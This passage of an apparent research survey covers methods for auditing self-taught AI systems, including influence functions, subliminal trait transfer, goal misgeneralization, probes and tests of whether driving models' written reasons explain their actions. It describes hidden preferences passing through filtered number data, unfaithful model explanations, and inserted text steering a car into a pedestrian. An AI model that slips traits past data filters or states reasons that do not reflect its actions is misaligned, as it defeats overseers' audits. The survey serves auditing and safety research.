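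To test whether the agents had become better at improving, the researchers moved them to an unfamiliar task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. Each version ran for 50 iterations with its improvement procedure held fixed. The original version produced graders with a median score of 0, while the evolved version reached 0.63. Transferring only the evolved improvement procedure gave almost the same result, so the gain came from that procedure.

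That zero exaggerates the difference, because the original grader failed only because it gave answers in the wrong format. When both versions could keep rewriting their improvement procedure for 200 iterations, they scored 0.64 and 0.61, a difference that was not statistically significant. Starting from a good existing grader, the system raised accuracy on the full benchmark from 56.1% to 60.1%. The evidence is therefore stronger for a head start on new tasks than for accelerating improvement, which the researchers say they have not established.

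Several other successors have higher reported scores than the original. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists one at 56.7% and another at 78.3% on a 60-task subset of SWE-bench. The systems used different language models, so the scores don't show how much of the gain came from better self-modification. However, Chen and colleagues also report that on a benchmark of reusable written procedures for agents, procedures written by people raised the success rate by 16.2 points, while those written by language models brought no measurable gain.

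In most of these systems, people still control the evaluation. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) lets the evaluator change along with the agents, but accepts a new evaluator only after checking it against known correct answers. An auditor has to keep every version of the evaluator, because a score of 0.7 from one version may not mean the same thing as 0.7 from the next.

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools while working on a task. A reviewer who approved the code before the task began would not have seen the tools the agent ended up using, so she would need a log of the changes it made during the task.

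## Tracing a behaviour back to its training data

The most direct way to find out where a system's behaviour came from is to keep all its training data and search it. Self-teaching systems train on a lot of data. Gigaflow's trillion (10¹²) steps of driving, for example, amount to roughly 170,000 steps for each of the 6 million weights in its two networks.

Assuming a record of one step takes a kilobyte, the complete log takes up a petabyte, or a thousand terabytes. At an assumed price of $20 per terabyte per month, storing it would cost $20,000 a month, more than twice the computing cost of the whole run. A company could afford that, and it could also shrink the log. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues saved memory during training by storing only the state of each simulated world and recalculating each car's observations as needed. A permanent log could save space the same way, since one stored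 world state covers all the road users in it.

Finding the records that matter is harder. Suppose the finished policy brakes too late for cyclists. An auditor who looked at one step per second would need about 32,000 years to read the log. She could search for late braking near cyclists, but that might still leave millions of steps. Many would come from versions of the policy that already had the habit, so they wouldn't show what caused it.

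### Estimating the influence of one example

Data attribution methods estimate how much each training example contributed to a behaviour. The obvious test is to retrain the system without the example and compare the results. With Gigaflow, each test would take up to ten days and cost several thousand dollars.

Influence functions are a shortcut that needs only the finished network. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, cite a 2017 paper by Koh and Liang for this approach. The influence of a training example on a test case is

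−∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(train).

Here ∇L(train) is the slope of the loss on the training example, with one number for each weight. It shows which way the example pulls the weights. H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the average training loss curves around the finished weights. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, converts the pull into the distance the weights move, which is smaller where the loss curves more sharply. ∇L(test) shows how much that movement changes the loss on the test case. The ᵀ means that the two lists of numbers are multiplied entry by entry and added up.

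For example, a policy might have a single weight w, the gap in seconds that a car waits for before entering a roundabout. It trains on 100 clips of human drivers, and the loss on a clip with gap x is (w − x)²/2. The best w is the average gap, say 4 seconds. In a test case where the right gap is 3 seconds, the slope of the loss is 4 − 3 = 1. In one training clip, a hesitant driver waited for a gap of 9 seconds, so the slope of the loss on that clip is 4 − 9 = −5. H is 1, and the clip's influence on the test loss is −(1 × 1 × −5) = 5.

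The positive sign means that giving this clip more weight would increase the test loss. Dropping the clip removes 1/100 of the total weight, so the predicted change in the test loss is −5/100 = −0.05. Retraining on the other 99 clips gives w ≈ 3.95 and an actual change of −0.049, so the shortcut is very accurate here.

The formula fits real networks less well because it assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss and that the loss is bowl-shaped around it. With 6 million weights, H would also have 36 trillion entries, so researchers have to approximate it. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) cites earlier work showing that practical influence calculations often estimate something other than the result of retraining without the example. It also points out that all the standard methods assume that removing one example leaves the rest of the data unchanged.

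### When one example changes all the later data

That assumption fails for any system that trains on its own output, because an example that changes one checkpoint also changes the data used to train the next one.

Suppose a self-driving car has a near miss in the first round of training and becomes overcautious, which by itself lowers its final score by 2 points. Because it drives slowly in the second round, it notices cyclists behind parked vans and learns to handle them, which raises its score by 5. An auditor who removes the near miss but keeps the second-round data finds that the score rises by 2, and concludes that the near miss was harmful. If she instead lets the altered car collect its own second-round data, it drives fast, never learns about the cyclists and scores 3 points lower than the original car, which shows that the near miss helped overall.

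Rege calls the first method replay. The second lets the learner collect its future data again. He proves that the two methods' estimates can have opposite signs even in a problem with two rounds and two possible actions. He also proves that replay cannot recover the true effect in general, even if the auditor could replay every possible continuation and knew each one's original probability. Two environments can give identical results in all of these replays and still respond differently to a changed policy.

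However, the auditor can reweight the logged data if the policy affects later data only through its choice of actions. For example, if the original policy entered a roundabout with probability 0.5 and the altered one would do so with probability 0.25, she gives each logged entry into the roundabout half its original weight. She must know both probabilities, and the original policy must sometimes have taken every action that the altered one might take. The method can fail if the system's parameters also affect which situations it meets in a way that nobody recorded. For example, engineers might choose new streets for a fleet to drive on after watching the current version's mistakes.

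Small learning rates also help, because each example then has little effect on what the policy does next. In Rege's two-action problem, the gap between replay and recollection shrinks with the square of the learning rate, so halving the rate cuts the gap to about a quarter.

### Attribution methods for reinforcement learning

*A Snapshot of Influence* (2025) avoids the problem by staying within one round of PPO, the training method that Gigaflow uses. During a round, the policy trains on a fixed batch of its own experience, so later events can't change the data. The method scores each record by comparing the direction that record pushes the weights with the direction that would improve a chosen behaviour.

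Such a score can be misleading over longer periods. In LunarLander, a simple game about landing a spacecraft, Liu and colleagues found records that looked harmful within one round but helped in the long run. The short-term scores also tended to overrate records from late in an attempt.

The paper's method, RL-IF, tracks how removing a record affects later rounds. Removing the record shifts the weights slightly, and each later gradient step multiplies this shift by 1 − ηH, where η is the learning rate and H is the curvature of the loss on that step's data. With η = 0.1 and H = 1, each step leaves 90% of the shift, so about 12% remains after 20 steps. If the curvature is negative, the shift grows. A second term accounts for the different data that the altered policy collects.

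To test the scores, Liu and colleagues removed groups of records, retrained with newly collected data, and checked whether the scores had ranked the groups correctly. A rank correlation of 1 means a perfect ranking, and 0 means a ranking no better than chance. On two simulated walking robots, RL-IF reached 0.19 and 0.22, while TracIn, an older method that compares slopes without following later training, reached 0.06 and 0.14.

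These correlations are low. A rank correlation of 0.22 means the scores account for about 5% of the variation in the ranking. The test also covered only two consecutive rounds, far fewer than a full training run. Leaving out the term for newly collected data made almost no difference, which suggests replay may often be good enough. But over two rounds, a removed record has little chance to affect later data, and Liu and colleagues say the effect may be larger elsewhere.

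Weak scores can still be useful for cleaning up data. Using RL-IF to discard the records that looked most harmful reduced the new experience needed to reach the same performance by over 40% on average across six standard tasks, though training took longer to run on two of them. The same approach made training more than three times as fast for a language model with 2.7 billion weights that was learning to write less toxic text. A filter only has to be right more often than wrong across thousands of records, whereas blaming a crash on one particular record requires much better accuracy.

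### A trait passed on through numbers

Even an investigator who found the responsible records might not recognize them. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a language model can pick up a trait from training data that appears to have nothing to do with it, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment, which has four steps:

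1. Instruct a teacher model to love cats.
2. Have it continue sequences of random three-digit numbers, such as 378, 232, 489.
3. Discard every answer that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
4. Train a student on the remaining answers. The student starts from the same model as the teacher but doesn't get the instruction about cats.

The researchers then ask the student to name its favourite animal, wording the question 50 different ways. In a later replication, *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), Feng, Springer and colleagues trained students on about 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher. With one training method, the student named the cat 87% of the time.

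A model with two weights, u and v, shows how this is possible. Suppose v is the strength of its preference for cats, the numbers it writes depend on u + v, and both weights start at 0. Raising v to 1 produces a teacher that prefers cats, and also raises u + v to 1. A student that also starts with both weights at 0 must bring u + v to 1 to match the teacher's numbers. Gradient descent moves both weights equally, so they end at u = v = 0.5. The student has picked up half of the teacher's preference for cats without training on anything about animals.

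This depends on the student having the same internal connections as the teacher. In a differently built student whose numbers depend on u − v, the same training would end at u = 0.5 and v = −0.5, and its preference for cats would be weaker than before. Cloud and colleagues proved more generally that, under suitable conditions, training on a teacher's output moves a student with the same starting weights in the teacher's direction, whatever the output is about. They found no transfer between models with independent starting weights.

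In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested this dependence with small Pythia language models with 160 million weights. They compared each student with control students trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher. The table shows how many students preferred the animal more strongly than every control did, and the median increase in the probability of naming it among those students.

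| What teacher and student had in common | Students above every control | Median increase among them |
|---|---|---|
| The same finished model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Initial random weights, but not the order of the original training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of the original training data, but not initial weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

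Transfer therefore does not require shared starting weights, but it is much weaker without them. The medians also leave out the students in which transfer failed, so the typical effect between different models is even smaller. Many of the strongest effects between different models appeared only after long training that also damaged the student's general use of language.

Self-training usually falls in the first row of the table. In STaR, for example, teacher and student both came from GPT-J. Similarly, a driving policy that trains on its own drives usually continues from the checkpoint that produced them. These experiments used language models, though, so they don't show how strong the effect would be in a driving policy.

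### How fragile the effect is

Nief and colleagues concluded that subliminal learning was an artifact of low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a training method that freezes the original weights and trains only a small addition to them. For a grid of 4,000 by 4,000 weights, full training adjusts 16 million numbers, while LoRA with a rank of 1 adjusts 8,000. In their tests, transfer was strongest at medium ranks and disappeared under full training.

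Feng and colleagues traced this pattern to the learning rate. Nief and colleagues had used the same rate for every rank, but low ranks need a higher one. With the best rate for each, transfer was strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily as the rank rose. The 87% figure comes from a student trained at rank 1. A student trained with full fine-tuning on the same amount of data named the cat only 3% of the time. But with 500,000 sequences, full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly, so the effect doesn't require LoRA. Feng and colleagues suggest that limited training favours simple changes to the network, and that a general liking for cats is a simpler way to fit the numbers than memorizing them. Because they chose the learning rate that gave the most transfer, their results don't show how strong the effect would be in ordinary use.

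The effect also depends on the prompt. Nief and colleagues trained one student to prefer wolves, using an opening instruction that identified it as ChatGPT. When tested with the same instruction, it named the wolf 97.9% of the time, compared with 0.9% when the instruction identified it as Qwen, the model it was based on. An auditor who tested only with the Qwen instruction would have missed the preference.

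Some traits don't transfer at all. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) explains the effect through steering vectors, which are directions in a network's activations that produce a certain behaviour when a researcher adds them. Steering could not produce preferences for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs, and students didn't learn these preferences from numbers either. In Tang and colleagues' smaller models, however, steering predicted little about transfer once they accounted for the strength of the teacher's own preference.

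Most of this work concerns favourite animals and similar preferences. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that a skill can also be passed on. A teacher trained to count letters wrote answers to everyday instructions, and a student trained on those answers got better at counting letters. A control student stayed at the original 26.6% accuracy. Feng and colleagues consider it unknown which more complex behaviours can transfer.

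### Why inspecting the data is not enough

A filter that reads each record separately can miss a signal that is spread over all of them. Tang and colleagues counted how often each number came first in a biased teacher's answers, then generated new sequences by drawing numbers at random with the same frequencies. These sequences transferred 40% to 92% as much of the preference as the originals did in the Pythia models, and 5% to 36% as much in the OLMo models. No single sequence in such a dataset is suspicious, because only the overall frequencies differ from normal.

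In a related experiment called phantom transfer, a teacher model with a hidden preference, for example for the United Kingdom, answered ordinary instructions. A language model that had been told what to look for removed answers with even subtle signs of the preference, yet students trained on the remaining answers still picked it up. According to Feng and colleagues, follow-up work found faint traces of the preference in those remaining answers, which people and language models can often spot by reading. A better filter might therefore have worked.

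A teacher model can pass on a preference without writing any of the training data. In logit-linear selection, researchers start from an existing dataset in which each question has a preferred and a rejected answer. They measure how much more a model favours the preferred answer when instructed to love owls, and keep the pairs with the largest increase. Feng and colleagues found that students trained on the selected pairs could pick up the preference for owls. An auditor who checked where each answer came from would find nothing wrong, because the preference entered through the choice of pairs. In a self-teaching system, the judge makes that kind of choice in every round.

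A teacher that only grades the student's text can also pass on a preference. In another of Tang and colleagues' experiments, the student wrote all the text, and the teacher supplied probabilities for each next word. A preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, even though the researchers had screened the text for references to bears.

The same data can be nearly harmless in one training run and harmful in another, as the 3% and 87% results show. Feng and colleagues therefore recommend that auditors of generated data consider how the developer will train on it. An auditor can conclude little from a clean data filter result unless she also knows the student's starting weights and training settings. Auditors may learn more from the trained weights. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) report a method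 that identified the hidden trait from the weights of nearly every student they tested.

### What developers can record

Developers can reduce many of these difficulties by saving the right information during training. A provenance record for a self-teaching system would include at least the following.

| Record | What an auditor can do with it |
|---|---|
| Model version that produced each example | Follow a habit back through earlier checkpoints |
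| Judge version and its decisions, including rejections | Find out what the loop was selecting for |
| Simulator version and random seeds | Generate the same drives again |
| Order of examples and training settings | Repeat a training step |
| Checkpoints and their starting weights | Restart training just before a suspect example, and check whether teacher and student share an origin |

*Regimes* (Nakajima, 2026) builds an improvement loop around such a record. The loop edits the instructions of a system that answers questions about long chat histories. A language model looks at the system's failures and proposes an edit, which must pass a series of tests. The last test uses 100 questions that the loop did not use to write the edit. Every diagnosis, test result and decision goes into a log that allows additions but no changes. The log also stores the language model's responses, so anyone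 who has it can rerun the whole process exactly without calling the model again.

Nakajima ran the loop on five different splits of the same 500 questions. Accuracy on the held-out questions rose by 5 to 10 percentage points in four of them and by 1 point in the fifth. The gain is modest and measures the effect of the improvement loop, not the value of keeping a log, because Nakajima did not compare runs with and without a log.

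The log helps explain the weak result in the fifth split, where the loop accepted six edits that together fixed seven answers and broke six. An edit passed the last test if it didn't lower the score, but Nakajima estimates that the score varies by 2 to 4 points between runs, so useless edits could pass by luck. He proposes a stricter threshold.

Replaying the log would not have revealed that variation, because the stored responses give the same score every time. Measuring it requires new calls to the model.

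A complete log can also contain a misleading result. In an early version of the loop, a programming error put the edited instructions in a part of the system that the test never used. As a result, none of the edits had any effect, and the loop discarded them all. The log of such a run would look like a series of fair tests in which the edits didn't help.

A log of gradient steps could be as complete as the log in Regimes, but replaying it exactly would reproduce the final weights without showing which training examples caused a particular behaviour.

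To find that out, the auditor has to restart training from a checkpoint saved before the suspect examples, leave them out, and let the system collect new data. She has to repeat this several times, because chance also affects the outcome. In a simulation loop this is expensive but possible, as long as the developer has kept the checkpoint and the simulator. This is impossible in a fleet loop, because the cars can't drive through last year's traffic again with different weights. The auditor would have to simulate that traffic, and her answer would depend on how realistic the simulation is.

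## Reading what a self-taught network has learned

An auditor who can't trace a behaviour to its training data can still examine the finished network to find out what rule it follows. Watching it drive is not enough, because different rules can produce the same driving in every case that came up in training. The car, for example, might yield to traffic in general or only where it detects a painted line. If every roundabout in the simulator has the line, another billion kilometres of driving there would not show which rule the network had learned.

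### The agent that ignored the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated this problem in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) using CoinRun, a video game in which a character avoids enemies and obstacles and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. They trained an agent with PPO on levels that varied in layout but always had the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they then moved the coin to random places, the agent still ran skilfully to the right-hand end and generally ignored the coin.

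This is called goal misgeneralization. The agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them for something other than what the reward formula rewards. It differs from reward hacking, which produces a high score, because this agent scored badly on the reward formula once the coin had moved.

The share of coins collected can hide the failure, because an agent running to the right often hits the coin by accident. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the moved coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

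More varied training helps. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. But in a maze game where the reward was a piece of cheese near the upper right corner, the agent kept relying on the corner until the cheese had appeared over quite a large area. The amount of variety needed differs from case to case, and the designers also have to think of the right thing to vary. They would probably not think to move the coin unless they already suspected that the agent was ignoring it.

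The agent's two networks had also learned different things. Langosco and colleagues gave the critic 950 images from the game and found that it predicted high rewards near the end of a level, whether or not a coin was visible. When they then made the end wall permeable, the critic's prediction peaked just before the wall, but the policy moved the agent straight through it all 114 times. The critic had apparently learned to value the wall, while the policy had learned to move right.

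None of this shows that the agent was searching for ways to reach a goal of its own, and Langosco and colleagues say they did not demonstrate such mesa-optimization. They propose a way to tell a misdirected agent from an incompetent one by calculating whether its movements are more probable for an agent pursuing a goal or for one following an arbitrary policy. In a small grid world, a policy that went to the goal's old location had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, compared with 0.07 for one that got stuck when its starting point changed. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

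### Probes and interventions

Researchers can also look for information inside the network. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier that tries to read one fact from the network's activations. To find out whether a driving network registers cyclists half hidden by a van, an engineer could take these steps:

1. Run the network on several thousand scenes and save the activations of one layer, with a label for whether a cyclist was there.
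2. Fit a simple classifier to most of the scenes. It typically computes the probability σ(w·h + b), where h is the list of activations, w and b are numbers fitted to the labels, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1.
3. Test the classifier on the remaining scenes.
4. While the network runs, shift its activations in the direction w or against it, and see whether the car drives differently.

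The classifier has to be simple because a powerful one might learn to recognize cyclists by itself, from raw image information that remains in the activations. Repeating the test on an untrained network helps rule this out.

A probe that passes the third step shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it. For example, a layer might have two activations. The first is 1 when the car ahead brakes, and the second is 1 when there is a cyclist. The network brakes whenever the first is above 0.5. A probe can read cyclists from the second activation with perfect accuracy, and if cars ahead often brake for cyclists, its output will even correlate with the network's braking. Only the intervention in the fourth step, here setting the second activation to 0, shows that the network doesn't use it, because the braking never changes.

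Interventions can also mislead. A large enough shift produces activations that no real scene would, and the car's response is then weak evidence of how it normally drives. A sensible control is to shift the activations by the same amount in a random direction.

### Chess concepts and Sokoban plans

AlphaZero is a good test for probes because it never saw a human game, so any human concept inside it must have come from self-play. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) reports that probes could accurately recover many human chess concepts from the trained network's activations. Probes at different stages of training showed that many concepts became readable around the time the network's knowledge of openings was developing rapidly.

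These probes show which concepts AlphaZero represents, but showing whether it acts on them requires other evidence. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022), a study of AlphaZero in the board game Hex, therefore paired probes with behavioural tests. It also mentions the continuing debate over what high probe accuracy means.

Probes are also limited because someone has to supply the labels, so they can find a concept such as king safety only if a person has already thought of it. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) searched AlphaZero's activations for concepts without using labels. The researchers kept a concept only if another AI agent could learn it and a mathematical comparison with human games suggested that it was new. They had no words for these concepts, so they illustrated them with chess puzzles and gave the puzzles to four of the world's top grandmasters to test whether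 people could understand and apply the concepts.

Four players are too few to show how teachable such concepts are in general. The grandmasters also received part of AlphaZero's search tree as an explanation, so they had more information than the positions alone. The method looks only for concepts that correspond to a single direction in the activations, and for only one concept behind each plan. The approach is still relevant to driving, because an auditor who probed the Tartu policies only for concepts from the highway code could easily miss their habit of giving way on the main road.

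*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) went on to the fourth step with a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto targets. "Model-free" means that the designers did not give the network a model of the game to search through, so any planning had to develop during training. Interventions on the network's activations changed its plan. This is better evidence than a successful probe, because if the plan were only a by-product of choosing moves, changing it could leave the moves the same.

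### What Gigaflow's networks respond to

Driving researchers can also change a network's input and measure how its output changes, as Cusumano-Towner and colleagues did with Gigaflow's policy and critic. To make their maps of danger, they placed an imaginary car at every position on a stretch of road, facing along the lane, and recorded the critic's predicted reward. The critic predicted a lower reward for a car taking a sharp corner at high speed. Near another vehicle moving at 36 km/h, the danger zone for a stationary car was in front of that vehicle. As the imaginary car's speed increased, the zone moved behind the other vehicle, where a fast car would run into it.

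These maps describe the critic, not the policy that drives the car. In CoinRun, the critic and the policy had learned different things, so a sensible danger map is only indirect evidence about the policy.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues therefore tested both networks by removing one road user at a time. They measured how much that road user's presence lowered the critic's predicted reward and, using mutual information, how much it revealed about the policy's action. If the car brakes with probability 0.9 when a cyclist is present and 0.1 when she is absent, and the two cases are weighted equally, the mutual information is about 0.53 bits. If the car brakes with probability 0.9 in both cases, the mutual information is 0.

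The critic and the policy sometimes responded to different road users. A speeding car approaching a queue at a red light lowered the critic's prediction, but might not change the policy's action if the waiting car had no way to respond. An auditor who looked only at the policy's actions would conclude that neither network had detected the speeding car.

Removing road users one at a time can understate their influence. If two cyclists ride side by side, the car will still brake when either one is removed, so both can score close to zero even though they are the reason it brakes.

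Other tests changed the scene in larger ways. When the researchers blocked the road 156 metres ahead, the policy chose another route. It changed lanes when a scripted vehicle cut into its lane, and it passed a vehicle that stopped unexpectedly ahead. It could also ignore a parked car only a few metres away. The policy uses distant and moving objects selectively, but the tests don't provide a rule for predicting what it will do in the next scene.

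### Whether a driving model's stated reasons explain its driving

Some newer driving systems seem easier to interpret because they output reasons for their actions as text. These vision-language-action models (VLAs) take in camera images and produce both text and a planned path. For example, a VLA might output text saying that the car is slowing down for a pedestrian, then a path in which the car slows down.

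Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish functional reasoning, which improves the driving, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model actually chose its action. Writing out reasons can help a model drive better even if they aren't why it chose its action. The survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes some designs in which the text can't be the cause, because the model derives both the text and the path from the same visual features and the path doesn't depend on the text.

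Where the path can depend on the text, researchers can replace the text and see whether the path changes. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this in the CARLA simulator in *VLADriveBench*. They first reinserted each model's own text using the same procedure. This changed nothing, so the procedure itself had no effect.

One of their models, ORION, wrote text that matched its changes of speed in 74% to 100% of cases, depending on the situation. The researchers then took a passage that ORION had written before braking and inserted it at every step of a drive on an empty road. The table shows how the passage and two altered versions of it affected the distance ORION planned to cover in the next three seconds.

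| Inserted text | Steps with a shorter planned distance | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| ORION's own braking passage | 81.9% | −0.44 m |
| The same words in random order | 81.4% | −0.43 m |
| The word "depicts", repeated | 90.4% | −0.85 m |

The text affects ORION's driving, but not through its meaning. "Depicts" appeared in all of ORION's text on this route, so the model may have learned some arbitrary association with the word. The text and the driving probably match because both depend on the same images.

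NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5 gave almost the opposite result. Its text matched its driving less often, but the meaning of inserted text affected how it drove. On an empty road, text about a car ahead made Alpamayo plan to travel 0.39 metres less over two seconds, and an instruction to accelerate made it plan to travel 0.08 metres more. After 5.9 seconds of driving with the text about a car, it had covered 20 metres less than normal.

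The same connection can cause a crash. Nguyen and colleagues put a pedestrian near the kerb and repeatedly inserted text saying that the road was clear. Alpamayo, which otherwise always stopped, hit the pedestrian in all four trials. It hit a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three out of four trials, but the text had no effect when a stopped car blocked the lane. Faithful text is useful to an auditor, but it also means that a mistake in the text can affect braking.

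Alpamayo was trained on real camera images, so the unfamiliar simulated ones may have made it rely more on text. Nguyen and colleagues therefore treat the size of these effects as an upper limit. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested Alpamayo on recordings of real driving. They changed the meaning of its text, for example from nudging right to nudging left, and subtracted the effect of a harmless paraphrase. They then compared the result with the effect of blanking out the cameras. Changes in meaning moved Alpamayo 1.5's path 14% to 19% as far. Blanking the cameras is an extreme comparison, though, and the most effective edit still moved the end of the path by about two metres.

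Deleting the text or replacing it with dots affected ORION and another model, AutoVLA, about five times as much as changing the text's meaning did. This agrees with the earlier finding that ORION responds to text without following its meaning.

*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict the results for Alpamayo 1.5. When given reasons that called for incompatible manoeuvres, the model kept to the same path. But this test used only one scene, while Manalu and colleagues used hundreds of recordings, so its evidence is much weaker. Both results can be true if the text matters mainly when the images leave some doubt, as the trials with the pedestrian and the stopped car suggest.

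Chembu and colleagues also compared 13 models and found almost no correlation (−0.1) between a model's error in predicting paths and its accuracy on questions about cause and effect in a scene. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.5, so the two could still be moderately correlated.

### Why matching text is weak evidence

Manalu and colleagues also checked whether the models went in the direction they had stated. AutoVLA did so in 187 of 202 scenes, although changing the meaning of its text had little effect on its path. Alpamayo 1.5 did so in only 71 of 155, no better than chance. The test may be unfair to Alpamayo, because it judges direction by the side on which the path ends. A car that nudges left around an obstacle on a right-hand bend still ends up to the right. But the result shows that an auditor can't use Alpamayo's "left" or "right" to predict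 where its path will end.

The researchers then edited objects out of the camera images. For example, if Alpamayo had given a stopped truck as its reason, they removed the truck and ran the model again. The models' new text no longer mentioned the missing object, so their reasons depend on what the cameras show. But the new path did not always match the new reason. In one case, the stated manoeuvre changed from a nudge right to a nudge left while the path stayed about the same.

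Foutter and colleagues prove that consistency among the scene, each step of the reasoning and the action is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. A model can write a consistent explanation and still compute its action without using that text. They also had a person compare 200 pairs of responses from Alpamayo models before and after reinforcement learning. The paths often improved even where the reasoning had stayed the same or got worse.

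They then trained a model with an additional judge, called Pinocchio, that rewards consistent reasoning. Its consistency score was 4% and 18% higher than with two other training methods. A model could raise this score by writing better justifications for actions it had already chosen. More convincingly, when the researchers altered images to create rare situations, the model trained with Pinocchio was 1.6 times as responsive as a leading model.

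Unfaithful text could still be useful as a warning. *Lost in Fog* (2026) disturbed the sensor input of Alpamayo R1, an earlier version, in 15,968 tests. The path moved by 21.8 metres on average when the written explanation changed, compared with 4.1 metres when the explanation stayed the same. A severe disturbance could change both independently, so this correlation doesn't show that one caused the other, but it is enough for a warning. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) studies how to check the agreement between text and path while the car is driving.

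### From six million weights to ten billion

Gigaflow's networks take little compute to test thoroughly because they have only 6 million weights and process no camera images. A scene with 20 neighbours has 2²⁰, or about a million, combinations of present and absent road users. At the 7.4 million decisions per second that Cusumano-Towner and colleagues report, an analyst could try them all in about 0.14 seconds. That would solve the problem of the two cyclists for that scene, but the result would be a table of a million responses, and each new scene would need its own table.

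Alpamayo 1.5 has about 10 billion weights and takes in video from several cameras. To remove a truck from the video, Manalu and colleagues had to outline it in every frame, correct the outlines by hand, and use another model to fill in the background. They needed 1,332 outlines to remove 157 objects. Testing every combination of objects this way would take far too much work, and a flaw in the filled-in background could affect the result.

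A larger model doesn't necessarily give more faithful reasons. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) gave OpenAI's large general-purpose model GPT-4o a driving scene with some false information in the text. GPT-4o described the situation correctly, then planned a path that followed the false information. The test showed what had influenced the path but not how, and OpenAI has not published the weights that outside researchers would need to investigate that.

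## Measuring what a round of training changed

An auditor who can't read a network's rule can still compare checkpoints from before and after a round of training. This usually means comparing their average scores on a set of test problems, but the average can rise even when the model loses some abilities it had before.

Suppose a model solves problems 1 to 5 of a ten-problem test, and after a round of self-training it solves problems 3 to 8. Its score has risen from 50% to 60%, but it has lost two problems while gaining three. The losses can matter more than the gains. If the problems were traffic situations and problem 1 was a child stepping out between parked cars, few people would accept losing the ability to handle it in exchange for changing lanes more smoothly in three others.

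Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Gains*, measure this with the corruption-to-learning ratio:

CLR = (problems solved before but not after) / (problems solved after but not before).

In the example, the ratio is 2/3, or about 0.67. A ratio above 1 means that the model lost more problems than it gained during training. Deciding whether a model "solves" a problem is the hard part, because a language model may get the same problem right on one attempt and wrong on the next.

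### An untrained model that seemed to change

Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights, for three rounds on its own answers to mathematics problems. One version trained on the answers that matched an answer key, as in STaR, and another on those that matched a majority vote. A third version trained on correct answers written by gpt-oss-120b, a much larger model from OpenAI, to show what an outside teacher could add. As a control, the researchers ran the same tests on a frozen copy of Qwen3-8B, which got no further training, so any change in its results must come from the measurement.

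The control made one attempt at each of 200 problems, then took the test again. It always chose the most probable next token, so it should have given the same answers both times. Instead, it appeared to lose the ability to solve nine problems and gain the ability to solve six, a ratio of 1.5 losses per gain. On one of the nine, its success rate over many attempts was 89.8% in both tests.

Most of this noise came from the server processing many requests together. When the researchers sent 64 requests at a time, the verdict changed on 16 of the 200 problems, compared with 4 when they sent one at a time. Even careful single-answer testing can therefore show gains and losses when the model has not changed.

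To fix this, Xu and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each problem and calculated the share that were right. The standard error of that share is at most √(0.25/128), or about 4.4 percentage points. They counted an unsolved problem as solved once that share reached 59%, and a solved one as unsolved once it fell below 41%. These thresholds are two standard errors above and below 50%. By this rule, one of the 200 problems changed from solved to unsolved for the frozen model, and none changed from unsolved to solved.

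Claims that a model has learned to solve problems previously out of its reach can be similarly misleading. Researchers often count a problem as "expanded" if the model got it wrong in all 128 attempts before training and right at least once in the attempts afterwards. The frozen model met this standard on 7 of 25 initially failed problems without any training. A low but nonzero success rate could explain this. If the model's true success rate on a problem is 0.5%, it will fail all 128 attempts about 53% of the time (0.995¹²⁸), and it will then have a 47% chance of at least one success in the next 128.

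The model answered each of the seven problems correctly only once, so requiring two correct answers removed every false expansion in that comparison. But each training run had begun with a fresh test of the untrained model, which gave eleven such tests and 110 ordered pairs to compare. Across those pairs, 5.8% of unreached problems still passed the stricter rule. One version of majority-vote training scored 4.8%, which is no better than not training.

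Xu and colleagues therefore pooled the eleven tests of the untrained model, which gave 1,408 attempts per problem, and compared each problem's result after training with that pool. For example, the untrained model might get a problem right 0 times in 1,408 and the trained model twice in 128. If training had changed nothing, the chance that both successes would fall among the last 128 of the 1,536 attempts is (128/1,536) × (127/1,535), or about 0.7%. A single success would fall there 8.3% of the time, so it is weak evidence. After correcting for testing many problems at once, they found no changes when they applied this method to each of the eleven tests of the untrained model.

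### What self-training gained and lost

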